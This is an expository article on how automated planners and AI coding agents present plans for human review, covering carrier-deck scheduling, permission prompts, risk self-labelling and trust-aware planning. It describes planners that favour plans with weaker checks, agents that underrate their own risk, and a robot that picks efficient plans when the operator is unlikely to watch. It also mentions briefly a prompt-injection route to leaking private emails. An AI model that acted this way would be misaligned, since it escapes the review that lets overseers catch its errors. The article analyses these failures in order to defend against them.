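# Automated planning with human review: how the way a plan is presented affects oversight

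## What plan review involves

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out in advance a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Engineers have built such programs for warehouses, airports, spacecraft and offshore energy sites. In many of these places, the program only proposes a plan, and a person reviews it by reading it and deciding whether it will run. This plan review takes time, which is well spent only if the reviewer sometimes stops a plan that should not run.

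A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal while minimising or maximising some quantity, called its objective. In *An Integrated Framework for Remote Planning*, a paper on robots for offshore energy sites, Carreno, Le Bras and colleagues describe the makespan, the time from the start of a plan to its end, as the most standard quantity to minimise. The operator is the person who reviews the plan and may approve, change or reject it.

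An operator reviews the plan because the planner's proof that it reaches the goal holds only within the planner's model of the world. *Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support* (Kambhampati and Talamadupula, 2015) describes the textbook version of the problem, in which the planner starts with a fully known initial state, fixed goals and a complete account of what each action does, so planning is pure inference. Those assumptions tend to fail when people are involved, because users are unsure of their preferences and some of the knowledge is in their heads. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens, in a workshop volume on planning shared between people and programs (Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan, eds., 2005), explain that a feature may be missing from the model because it is too specific to be worth encoding, or because the modellers forget it until they see a "solution" that violates it. They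 conclude that where the stakes are high, the system should support close scrutiny and a final human approval.

### A plan of five steps

A plan consists of actions, and each action has preconditions (what must be true before it can start), effects (what is true afterwards) and a cost. Carreno and colleagues print part of a plan for two wheeled robots and a drone that inspect an industrial site. The table below shows actions from that plan for one of the wheeled robots. The start times and durations come from the printed plan. It does not list preconditions and effects, so the table gives those that each action clearly implies.

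| Action | Start | Duration | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the boiler | 0.0 | 166.3 | Enough charge, a clear route | Robot at the boiler |
| Read the boiler pressure | 166.3 | 20.0 | Robot at the boiler, working sensor | Pressure known |
| Drive to the valve | 186.4 | 81.7 | Enough charge, a clear route | Robot at the valve |
| Inspect the valve by camera | 268.0 | 50.0 | Robot at the valve, working camera | Valve inspected |
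| Turn the valve | 318.0 | 30.0 | Robot at the valve, drone in position | Valve turned |

These five actions take 348 units of time, and in this model the sequence is sound because each action creates the conditions the next one needs. But the fourth action, the inspection, ends at 318.038, and the fifth, the turning, starts at 318.039. If the camera shows a cracked valve, nobody has time to notice before the turning starts.

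An engineer worried about cracked valves could add a check, a point where the operator must look at something and decide before the work continues. If looking at the picture and deciding takes 60 units of time, the plan now takes 408, about 17 per cent longer, and a planner that minimises total time will rank it below the version without the check. The planner would rank the version with the check higher only if its model included cracked valves and a penalty for them.

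### The carrier deck planner

Naval officers plan the movements on an aircraft carrier's deck by hand. According to MIT News, they push metal cut-outs of planes around a tabletop diagram known as the "Ouija board". The Deck operations Course of Action Planner (DCAP) is a research prototype that gives part of this work to an algorithm. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a design in which the operator sets goals, the algorithm builds a schedule, and the schedule takes effect only when the operator approves it. DCAP has run on a simulated deck and, in one demonstration, with miniature vehicles.

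When a returning aircraft has a fuel leak, for example, the display shades its box red and moves it to the top of the list. A vertical red line on the timeline of the catapults and landing strip marks the deadline for a new plan. The algorithm runs only when the operator decides that the old schedule will no longer work and presses a button to request another.

The operator then sets the goals by dragging four groups (aircraft in the air, aircraft on deck, crew and support vehicles) onto five priority levels, which become weights in the objective. The operator can also mark individual aircraft as priorities and drag their timelines to suggest earlier or later times for their tasks.

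The version of the planner that Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, tested then minimises

cost = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ × Cᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the time at which aircraft i completes its task j, and pᵢ is that aircraft's priority on a scale from 1 to 5. Every aircraft starts at 3, and one with a leak goes to 5. Some limits are absolute: an aircraft with a leak must begin its landing before a set time, and certain pairs of catapults cannot launch together. The operator's own suggestions are softer. The planner may depart from them by a margin, and if no schedule fits within the margin, the program widens it until one does. An operator may therefore receive a plan that bends the request. In 2011 the designers were still working on a way for the display to point this out.

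The proposed schedule appears next to the current one. Each aircraft's timeline splits lengthwise, with current tasks above and proposed tasks below, and the timeline for the catapults and landing strip is duplicated in the same way. A diamond with one quadrant for each of the four groups summarises the change. A small green triangle means the group does better under the proposed schedule, and a large red one means it does worse. If satisfied, the operator clicks to accept the proposal.

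According to its designers, the display must give the operator enough information to decide that a new plan is needed, convey the operator's goals to the algorithm, and help the operator judge the plan it returns. Judging the plan is the hardest part, because the operator has to notice what the algorithm left out. In MIT News, Jason Ryan, one of DCAP's developers, gives the example of a deck handler who knows that a certain pilot has a history of shaky landings and may move him up the landing order to leave time for a second attempt. The algorithm's objective has no term for the pilot's record. Early tests revealed a more obvious gap. When a crew member walked through the safety zone around a catapult, the planner treated the catapult as permanently out of service and scheduled around it.

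The 2013 tests show how much a valid plan can differ from the one an expert would choose. A person replanned after the same failures with the planner and with nine rules of thumb collected from naval personnel, in 30 simulated runs of each method. In a scenario with twenty aircraft waiting to land, the one leaking fuel moved forward 11 places in the landing order under the rules and one place under the planner. On average, all the aircraft had landed after 54.4 minutes with the planner and 55.5 with the rules.

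Moving one place was enough under the planner's constraints, because the aircraft landed with fuel above the critical level. The planner's objective has no separate term for extra margin beyond that level. Ryan and colleagues saw no major rise in fuel violations and suggest that schedules may have more slack than the experts assume. They also note that the experts' buffer protects against unforeseen events, and that operators may trust the planner less without it. I would not call either schedule the right one on this evidence. Plan review is meant for choices like this, but the green and red diamond gives reviewers little help because none of its four quadrants shows fuel margin.

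These tests compared schedules and did not check whether operators would reject proposals with planted errors. The 2011 paper reports that a full usability study had not yet taken place. DCAP clearly shows what operators have to do in plan review, but it gives no measure of how well they do it.

### When the operator decides, and what happens if nobody answers

DCAP uses plan-level approval, in which the operator makes one decision on the whole plan before it runs. AI agents that show a plan before acting work the same way. Action-level approval instead requires a separate decision on each action as it comes up during the run. In the valve example, an operator using plan-level approval would read the table and agree to all five lines. With action-level approval, the operator would see the camera picture before the robot touched the valve.

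A decision made before the run is easy to act on because no robot has moved yet, but it rests on forecasts. These are poor on the carrier deck, where Ryan and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to predict precisely when vehicles will get in each other's way. A decision during the run can draw on what has actually happened, but it requires an interruption and may come too late to change the general shape of the plan. Other activity can also continue while a plan awaits approval "before the run". In the DCAP simulation, unaffected aircraft carry on while the operator replans.

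A reviewer who inspects a plan after it has been carried out has all the facts but can no longer stop anything. The reviewer can still undo a reversible action or improve the next plan. Carreno and colleagues' system supports such improvements by comparing predicted with actual progress, so that users can correct wrong assumptions before later missions.

Systems that schedule review at the same point can still differ in whether the machine has authority to act when the operator says nothing. Under management by consent, the machine waits until the operator explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Either rule can apply to the same plan and display, but if the operator is distracted, the work halts under consent and continues under exception.

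In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not very critical. That is understandable, since every request for consent adds to the pilot's work. Miller, in the same 2005 workshop volume as Kirkpatrick and colleagues, states the general rule that the more authority a supervisor delegates, the more the supervisor's workload falls.

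People who must consent to a plan can still miss its problems, though. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each scenario contained a conflict, meaning that either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automated flight systems carried it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse, but often didn't because they had not noticed the conflict. They did worse under time pressure, and especially badly with conflicts in how the automation carried out the instruction. They were most likely to miss conflicts where the automation did more than they expected.

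Together, this result and the survey show that time pressure makes pilots more willing to let the automation act unless they stop it, and also makes their explicit consent less informative. Switching between requiring consent and letting the automation act unless stopped does not solve the problem, because people notice less when they are hurried.

### How to describe a good or bad review

Suppose an operator reviews 200 plans, of which 20 contain an error, and stops 14 of those 20. The catch rate, the share of errors the operator stops, is 70 per cent. If the operator also stops 18 of the 180 sound plans, those 18 are false alarms, and the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent.

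The catch rate and the false-alarm rate need to be read together. An operator can catch every bad plan by rejecting all plans, or avoid false alarms by approving all of them, without distinguishing good plans from bad. So if a new display raises the catch rate, the false-alarm rate is needed to tell whether the display only made operators more suspicious.

The six bad plans that got through are cases of overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or its lack of a warning, instead of looking and thinking for oneself. But an operator can also look carefully and still miss a problem because the display lacks the relevant fact. Olson and Sarter mostly attribute their pilots' failures to poor feedback from the system and difficulty predicting what it would do next. Telling people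 to be more vigilant may help against automation bias, but it won't help when the display leaves out information they need.

Workload is the demand a task makes on the operator's limited attention and effort. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task they have just done for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. Researchers combine the six ratings into one score, sometimes after weighting them by how much each factor mattered to the task.

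A low workload score can mean either that a plan needs less checking or that the operator is checking less. In the robot and valve example, a new version of the planner might return a plan without the 60-unit check. The new plan may no longer turn the valve, because the goal never required it, in which case the operator has lost nothing by not looking. Or the robot may turn the valve exactly as before, but without anyone seeing the picture first. Both plans are faster and spare the operator a decision, and with either one the operator will probably report less workload and find fewer errors.

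## Why a plan may need fewer checks, and who gains

A plan may need fewer checks because its steps are safer or easier to undo. It may also have fewer checks because one approval covers several steps, or because someone has labelled some steps as routine. An operator may look less carefully at a plan that resembles earlier ones, even if the number of checks stays the same. In each case the operator spends less time on review. Whether the operator gains depends on how many errors get through and how much harm they do.

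### An overnight database move

This example and its numbers are invented. An operator has to move a company's database to a new server overnight, and a planner searches for the plan that takes the least total time, including five minutes of operator review for each check.

Plan A moves the live database in 60 minutes and pauses six times so the operator can check, for example, that the backup is complete, that no application is still writing to the database, and that the new server has as many rows as the old one. Plan B works on a copy, takes 70 minutes, and needs two checks. Plan C has the same steps as plan A, but the operator approves all of them at once before the run.

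Each plan has a 10 per cent chance of a serious error. The operator's catch rate is 80 per cent with plan A, 50 per cent with plan B and 30 per cent with plan C. An error that the operator misses costs 1,000 minutes under plans A and C, because it damages the live database. Under plan B it costs 100 minutes, because the original is still intact. An error that the operator catches costs nothing. The expected cost of missed errors is the undetected harm:

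undetected harm = chance of an error × share of errors missed × cost of a missed error

For plan A this gives 0.10 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 20 minutes. The operator's total is the planner's total plus the undetected harm.

| Plan | Run | Review | Planner's total | Undetected harm | Operator's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: live database, six checks | 60 | 30 | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| B: copy, two checks | 70 | 10 | 80 | 5 | 85 |
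| C: live database, one approval | 60 | 5 | 65 | 70 | 135 |

The planner picks plan C, which is the worst of the three for the operator. Without plan C, the planner and the operator would both pick plan B, even though it has four fewer checks than plan A. The planner picks plan C because its objective includes the time that checks take but leaves out the harm they prevent.

### When the planner and the operator want the same plan

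A plan with fewer checks serves the operator only if

time saved > added undetected harm

Switching from plan A to plan B saves 10 minutes and reduces undetected harm by 15 minutes, so the operator gains on both counts. Switching to plan C instead saves 25 minutes but adds 50 minutes of undetected harm.

Plan C could still be the right choice if its one check caught enough errors. If it catches a share c of them, the operator's total is 65 + 100 × (1 − c). This is lower than plan A's 110 only if c is above 55 per cent, and lower than plan B's 85 only if c is above 80 per cent. To beat plan B, the single check would have to catch more errors than plan A's six checks catch together.

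Rarer errors would also make plan C, the planner's choice, the best one for the operator. If the chance of an error were 1 per cent in all three plans, the operator's totals would be 92, 80.5 and 72. If the chance were above about 2.3 per cent, plan B would again be better for the operator.

These totals assume that the same person bears the burden of both the review and the errors. If a missed error mostly hurts the company's customers, an operator who wants to go home may prefer plan C as well. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) avoids this complication by assuming that the human supervisor is accountable for what a robot does. In its example, a robot must bring an employee some coffee and a parcel. It can make two deliveries, or put both on one tray and save a trip. Planning and carrying out two deliveries takes the robot 17.80 units, against 13.54 for the single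 tray.

Some supervisors would accept the tray, but others would expect the coffee to spill on the parcel. In the model, a supervisor who expects a spill loses 20 units if the robot uses the tray while nobody is watching. Sengupta and colleagues assume that the robot isn't malicious, but using the tray lowers its costs, which don't include the supervisor's 20 units. Checking also has a cost for the supervisor, 0.95 units for reading the plan for two deliveries and 8 for watching the whole run.

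A planner can also leave out undetected harm because its designers assume that checks always work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that decides when an AI agent should pause for the user during a long task. The scheduler minimises the expected time to finish, including the time to confirm a result, find the first wrong step, correct it and redo the work that follows. Once the user has verified a step, the model treats all earlier steps as correct, so missed errors add nothing to the expected time. Under that assumption, undetected harm in the database example would be zero for every plan, and plan C would be best for everyone.

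The assumption did not always hold in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study. In 5 of 40 trials, participants failed to identify an existing error. Two of these were hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent had made a mistake. In the other three, from a cooking game, participants saw that the result was wrong but could not find where it first went wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model accounts only for time, and suggest that future versions include money and risk and make checks compulsory for high-stakes actions.

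### Steps that are safer or easier to undo

Plan B needs fewer checks because the original database survives a mistake. Some AI agents skip review for similar reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which the company's coding agent takes certain actions without review, such as reading files and editing files inside the project folder. Reading a file changes nothing, and version control lets the user see and reverse the edits.

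This reasoning fails if the agent is wrong about what a step touches. Anthropic lists this among the causes of dangerous actions, giving the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for one set aside for testing. Suppose plan B's "copy" is connected to the live database. A missed error would then cause 1,000 minutes of harm instead of 100, and undetected harm would rise from 5 minutes to 50. The operator's total would be 130 minutes, worse than plan A, while the planner's total would still be 80.

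The operator doesn't have to be certain that the copy is separate, though. On these numbers, plan B is better than plan A as long as the chance that the copy is live is below about 56 per cent. The operator can also use one of the two checks to confirm that the copy is separate.

Undoing a step can carry risks of its own. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) describes a system that grants permissions to AI agents by risk score. The system approves a request automatically if the highest risk score in the request and the model's uncertainty are both below their thresholds. In the paper's worked example, restoring a database from backup scores 7 out of 10 and the risk threshold is 8, so a request for the restore alone could go through without human review. Yet a restore normally discards whatever users have written since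 the backup. If a plan's safety depends on restoring a backup, the operator should know what data would be lost.

### One approval for several steps

Plan C takes the same actions as plan A, but the operator decides on all of them before the run. The new server has no rows at that point, so the operator cannot check the row count however carefully they read the plan. If 45 per cent or more of serious errors become visible only during the run, plan C cannot reach the catch rate it needs to beat plan A. If 20 per cent or more do, it cannot beat plan B.

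A single approval for the whole plan helps when the error is in the order of the steps. Suppose a plan deletes the old database and then compares the row counts. Each step looks reasonable alone, and the operator is more likely to notice the problem when reading them together. Anthropic applies the same logic to its automatic reviewer, a language model that decides whether to approve actions in place of a person. When the agent chains several commands together, the reviewer has to judge the whole chain as one action.

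Some evidence suggests that people give whole plans more thought than individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of individual permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. Neither figure measures how many problems users catch. Most individual prompts are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a safe plan because they wanted something else. Still, the figures suggest that approval of a whole plan needn't be a formality.

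Bundling can also put future actions under one approval. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an example in OpenCode. If the user chooses "always allow" for a command that saves changes to a project's history, the permission covers later commands that begin with the same two words, whatever follows them. This is much narrower than allowing every command, but the user has still approved details they have not seen.

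### Steps labelled as routine

In some systems, the planner decides which of its own steps need a check. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit in which the language model that proposes an action can also rate the action's risk as low, medium, high or unknown. The toolkit's built-in policy compares this rating with a threshold, which is "high" by default, so an action that the model rates as low runs without a check.

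A low rating doesn't make the action any safer. A correct rating saves the operator time at little risk, but if the rating is wrong, the operator never gets the chance to catch the error.

Labels can also come from a tool's supplier. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, lets suppliers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. A program may then skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one. The standard requires programs to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted supplier, since a supplier could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. In practice, most programs trust a supplier if the user has installed its tool.

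A label may be wrong without any bad intent. *Harness Engineering* found that OpenCode describes its file-editing tool as returning an error if the agent hasn't read the file first, but nothing in the source code tracks what the agent has read. A planner that relied on the description would count on a protection that doesn't exist.

A harder problem is that even accurate labels can miss a risk, because the risk of a step depends on the steps around it. Searching a user's email is harmless in itself, but if the agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker could hide an instruction on a web page that makes the agent find private emails and send them out. In a database plan, one step might copy customer records to a test server, and a later step might open that server to outside contractors. Both steps may be routine, but together they expose the records. The Model Context Protocol's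 maintainers therefore value labels that help a program reason about combinations of tools more than labels that describe a single tool.

Operators write poor labels too. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created their own rule for letting shell commands through. Many of these rules allow anything that runs in a programming language such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything the user can, and Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing every command, even though they may sound limited.

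### Plans that look familiar

An operator who approves a similar database move every month will probably read the next plan faster. This is reasonable if the earlier moves went well and the new one resembles them in the ways that matter, because past success is evidence that errors are rare. It is risky when the plan looks the same but one detail has changed, such as the address of the target server.

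Zhou and colleagues found errors that are easy to miss in this way. The most common agent error in their preliminary study was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. In a travel task, the agent listed 4 July as the selected start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A user who expects 4 July and reads only the list will find nothing wrong. Similarly, Olson and Sarter's pilots were most likely to miss conflicts in which the automation did more than they expected.

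People may also overestimate how reliable an agent is on everyday tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' main study, participants expected fewer checks for tasks that seemed simple, and many considered filling a shopping cart trivial. But shopping had the lowest accuracy per step of the three tasks, at 87.5 per cent, a figure the researchers had set from earlier runs. If errors are independent, the agent would complete all eight shopping steps correctly only about 34 per cent of the time.

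Suppose the operator in the database example recognises plan A from last month, spends one minute on each of the six checks instead of five, and catches 40 per cent of errors instead of 80. The planner's total falls from 90 minutes to 66, while the operator's rises from 110 to 126. A planner that estimates review time from past reviews would therefore rank familiar-looking plans higher, and one that also models whether anyone is watching could exploit this further. The size of this effect in practice is unclear because neither Zhou and colleagues nor Olson and Sarter varied how familiar a plan looked.

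### Removing checks that catch nothing

Checks take attention as well as time, so a plan can also have too many of them. Suppose four of plan A's six checks concern things that never go wrong. Without them, the planner's total falls to 70 minutes. If the catch rate stays at 80 per cent, the operator's total falls from 110 to 90. If the operator concentrates more on the two remaining checks and catches 90 per cent of errors, it falls to 80, which is lower than plan B's. Even if the catch rate dropped to 65 per cent, the operator would still be better off than with all six checks.

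Plan B's checks are open to the same objection. They take 10 minutes and reduce undetected harm from 10 minutes to 5, so on these numbers the operator should drop both. But that calculation assumes the copy is separate from the live database. If there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that it isn't, both checks are worth the 10 minutes they take.

Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts when there are many of them. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), and they did worse after many earlier prompts. The company's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

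This is a strong reason to doubt that more prompts always mean better oversight. But Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The study also compared people with an automatic reviewer. It did not test whether people catch more of the dangerous commands once the useless prompts are removed, which the argument for fewer checks depends on. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include moving a live database.

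### Charging the planner for undetected harm

The obvious fix is to add undetected harm to the planner's objective. With the numbers in the table, the planner would then minimise the operator's total and pick plan B. But someone has to supply the chance of an error, the catch rate and the harm from a missed error for every plan, and it is convenient to take these figures from the planner.

If the planner supplies the estimates, one wrong estimate is enough to bring back plan C. This happens if the planner puts plan C's chance of an error at 2.5 per cent instead of 10, its catch rate at 85 per cent instead of 30, or the time lost to a missed error at 250 minutes instead of 1,000. Such mistakes can occur without deception. When a planner compares thousands of plans, some of its estimates will be too low by chance, and a search for the lowest total tends to select plans with those estimates.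 A planner that learns from approvals may also come to favour plans that merely look acceptable.

Risk labels are also too coarse for this calculation. For example, the scoring guide in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) gives the same score to an agent whose unapproved actions probably led to mild harm and one whose unapproved actions possibly led to severe harm. A planner cannot tell from that score whether saving 25 minutes is worth the risk.

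Records of earlier runs are a better source for the chance of an error. Zhou and colleagues suggest using logs from real use, since agents often do better on benchmarks than in practice, and updating the estimate after each success or failure. This works only if the log includes the errors that review missed. If it includes only the errors the operator caught, plan A will appear to fail 8 per cent of the time, plan B 5 per cent and plan C 3 per cent, and plan C will look the safest because its review is the weakest. The catch rate also has to come from outside the log, for instance from tests with seeded errors, which are errors someone has put in a plan on purpose.

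Another option is to give the planner less influence over the labels, and OpenHands has moved in this direction since 2025. According to *Harness Engineering*, it now also has fixed rules for actions such as catastrophic deletions, and it can use the worst of several ratings. The agent's own rating can then add a check but cannot remove one that a rule requires. An action that the agent underrates and no rule covers will still go unchecked.

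Anthropic uses a separate reviewer that never receives the agent's explanations. The version Anthropic first described saw only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that the agent could not persuade it to approve something. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the reviewer did worse on a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Without them, it still let through 17 per cent of these cases, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public or private.

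The harm from a missed error is the easiest of the three numbers to remove from the planner's control. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers distinguish hints, which are useful even if some are wrong, from contracts, which something other than the label has to enforce. If the word "copy" in plan B comes from the planner, it is only a hint. If the company gives the planner an account that can write to the copy but cannot access the original, a mistake in the planner's description can no longer damage the live database.

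## Plans that match what the operator expects

A plan is easier to review if the operator already had something like it in mind. Explicable planning produces such plans by using two models, the planner's own model of the task and an estimate of what the operator believes about the task and the machine's abilities. Where the two differ, the planner's best plan may look wasteful or even impossible to the operator.

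Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) illustrate this with a Mars rover in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*. A software update lets the rover carry all its samples at once, but a Martian watching it knows only the old version. To send a picture of an object, the rover only needs to drive to a point with a clear view and take the picture. The Martian expects it to collect a soil sample first, send the soil data, empty its store, collect a rock sample and send the rock data. Meeting that expectation takes six actions at the viewpoint instead of one.

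In their definition, a plan is explicable if the robot can carry it out and its cost in the operator's model is close to that of the lowest-cost plan in that model. Suppose the operator thinks the best route takes 8 minutes and the robot's route takes 11. The distance from the expected plan is then 3 minutes. If the robot's route passes through what the operator believes is a wall, its cost in the operator's model is infinite.

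The planner rarely has a full description of what the operator believes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a textbook on planning around people's expectations, describes a planner that learns a labelling model to use in place of that description. The planner then minimises a weighted sum of the plan's cost and its distance from the expected plan.

A plan can be close to what the operator expects and still be unsafe. If neither the planner nor the operator has thought of cracked valves, a plan that turns a cracked valve will match the operator's expectations. An explicable plan does make departures from those expectations easier to notice, since there are fewer to examine.

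### Changing the plan or explaining it

When the planner's plan differs from the one the operator expects, it can either choose a less efficient plan that is closer to the expected one, or keep its own plan and explain it. In this research, an explanation is a list of corrections to the operator's model, such as "the passage between these two rooms is open". The explanation is complete when the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model.

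Chakraborti and colleagues' method, MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm), chooses the plan and the explanation together. It searches through possible sets of corrections, finds the best plan under each, and minimises

number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan

The extra cost is the difference between the plan's cost and that of the lowest-cost plan in the planner's own model. The designer sets α, the number of corrections that count as much as one unit of extra cost. When α is zero, MEGA picks the plan that needs the fewest corrections. When α is large, it picks the planner's lowest-cost plan, with the shortest explanation that justifies it.

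In one demonstration, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects. The robot's most efficient route goes through a gap where a wall has collapsed, but explaining it requires three corrections to the map, because two passages are newly open and one is blocked. The robot could instead clear rubble from another corridor, which is less efficient, but then it would only have to explain that the expected route is blocked. MEGA clears the rubble when α is low and uses the gap when α is higher.

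Averages from the paper's user study show how α changes the choice. The last column applies the formula to them.

| Plan | Corrections | Plan cost | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's cheapest | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 10.5α |

With these figures, the explicable plan has the lowest total when α is below about 0.13, the balanced plan when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the planner's optimal plan when α is above 0.5. These thresholds are only illustrative because the averages come from different sets of problems.

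The formula doesn't include the operator's effort. It counts each correction as one, however hard that correction is to understand. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that later versions should include the difficulty of understanding plans and explanations.

In the study, 27 participants played the commander. Each saw 12 maps and judged whether the plan shown was the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Participants asked for explanations about equally often for the planner's optimal plans and the balanced ones, since both looked inefficient on the old map. They asked much less often for explicable plans, but still did so about a third of the time, even though those plans were the best ones on the map in front of them. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded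 caution, and partly to the difficulty of working out the best route.

Participants were told they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, but the study contained none. It supports the claim that explicable plans reduce requests for explanation, but it can't show whether they change the catch rate.

Explanations also carry a risk, because MEGA only moves the operator's model towards the planner's. If the robot's model wrongly shows a passage as open, the commander will adopt the mistake and find the plan sensible. But the commander learns from the explanation exactly what to check, perhaps by asking for a camera picture of the passage. An explanation is most useful for review when the operator can test it against something other than the planner's model.

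### Planning around trust

Choosing an expected plan or explaining an unexpected one makes sense only if someone is watching. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) consider a robot whose operator watches some tasks but not others. The more the operator trusts the robot, the less likely they are to watch.

Before each task, the robot finds out the operator's current level of trust, for instance by asking questions. The implementation has four levels, each with its own task. The robot then chooses between an explicable plan and its own cheapest plan. (The general model also allows a compromise between them.)

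If the robot follows the explicable plan, trust rises by one level. If it follows the most efficient plan and the operator isn't watching, trust also rises, because the operator learns only that the robot reached the goal. If the operator is watching, the unexpected plan may lower trust, and this is more likely the stranger the plan looks.

The expected cost of a single task is

expected cost = (1 − w) × cost if unwatched + w × cost if watched

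where w is the chance that the operator watches. An operator who sees an unexpected plan is likely to stop it, so the watched cost includes the work done up to that point and a penalty for not reaching the goal. The robot minimises the sum of these costs over all future tasks, with later tasks counting for less.

Consider an invented case. The expected plan costs 12 whether or not anyone watches. An efficient plan costs 8 if nobody watches, but 30 if the operator watches and stops it. Its expected cost is

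(1 − w) × 8 + w × 30 = 8 + 22w

The efficient plan's average cost is below the expected plan's cost of 12 when w is less than 4/22, or about 18 per cent. If the operator watches half the time, the efficient plan costs 19 on average, so the planner chooses the expected one. The average falls to 10.2 if the operator watches 10 per cent of the time, and the planner then chooses the efficient plan.

Starting with expected plans has a further benefit for a planner that looks ahead, because each one raises the operator's trust and makes the operator less likely to watch the next task. Being stopped would also reduce that trust, so the planner would not switch until w was somewhat below 18 per cent.

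Zahedi, Verma and colleagues ran their model with different settings. It most often produced a policy of this kind, which used explicable plans at the two lower levels of trust and the most efficient plans at the two higher levels. They then tested the policy with 79 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students, who supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, a participant could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images.

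Using data from the groups that did not see the trust-aware policy, the researchers estimated that people watched 72 per cent of the time at the lowest level of trust, and 64, 52 and 23 per cent at successively higher levels. In the invented case, the efficient plan is not worthwhile even at 23 per cent, but it would be if the penalty for being stopped were smaller. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring*, also fitted models to data from a web study to predict how likely a person is to monitor at a given level of trust.

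The trust-aware robot's total cost, counting both its plans and the participants' monitoring time, averaged 156, compared with 3,170 for a robot that always chose explicable plans. By the last round, trust in the trust-aware robot was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for a robot that chose at random and 0.39 for one that always used its lowest-cost plan.

The difference in cost comes mostly from one task. At the highest level of trust, the explicable plan costs 500 and the lowest-cost plan 19. In the other three tasks, explicable plans cost between 8 and 17, and the lowest-cost plans between 6 and 8. Six rounds of the first task add 3,000 to the total cost of the robot that is always explicable. The direction of the result is plausible, but the size of the saving is a poor guide to tasks where the expected plan is only slightly worse.

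### If the planner is right, and if it is wrong

When the planner's model is correct, switching to the efficient plan helps everyone. In the invented case, an operator who stops the efficient plan raises the job's cost from 8 to 30 without preventing any problem. The same is true of the Martian who insists on soil samples. When the operator trusts the robot, the robot can skip the extra work and the operator can spend the time on something else.

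If the planner's model is wrong, the operator's objection may be the only thing that could stop a bad plan. The planner uses the efficient plan when the operator is unlikely to be watching, so its errors do damage when they are least likely to be caught. At a monitoring rate of 10 per cent, nine out of ten faulty plans run unseen. The operator's earlier experience offers little protection, because it comes mostly from watching expected plans, which don't rely on the faulty part of the model.

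The cost formula treats every stopped plan as a loss, even if stopping it prevented something worse. Suppose the efficient plan has a chance e of going wrong, and each failure that nobody sees costs 200. If the operator watches 10 per cent of the time, the expected cost becomes

10.2 + 0.9 × 200 × e = 10.2 + 180e

The efficient plan is now better than the one the operator expects only if e is below 1 per cent. If e is 5 per cent, the efficient plan's true expected cost is 19.2, but a planner that ignores e still calculates it as 10.2 and switches to that plan.

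Zahedi, Verma and colleagues explicitly assume throughout that the robot's model is correct. They say that otherwise the robot should allow for a small chance of failing while nobody watches, with a large penalty for failure. A robot that did so might stop short of building complete trust. It would still need a realistic estimate of that chance, and a planner whose map omits a locked door has no particular reason to allow for one.

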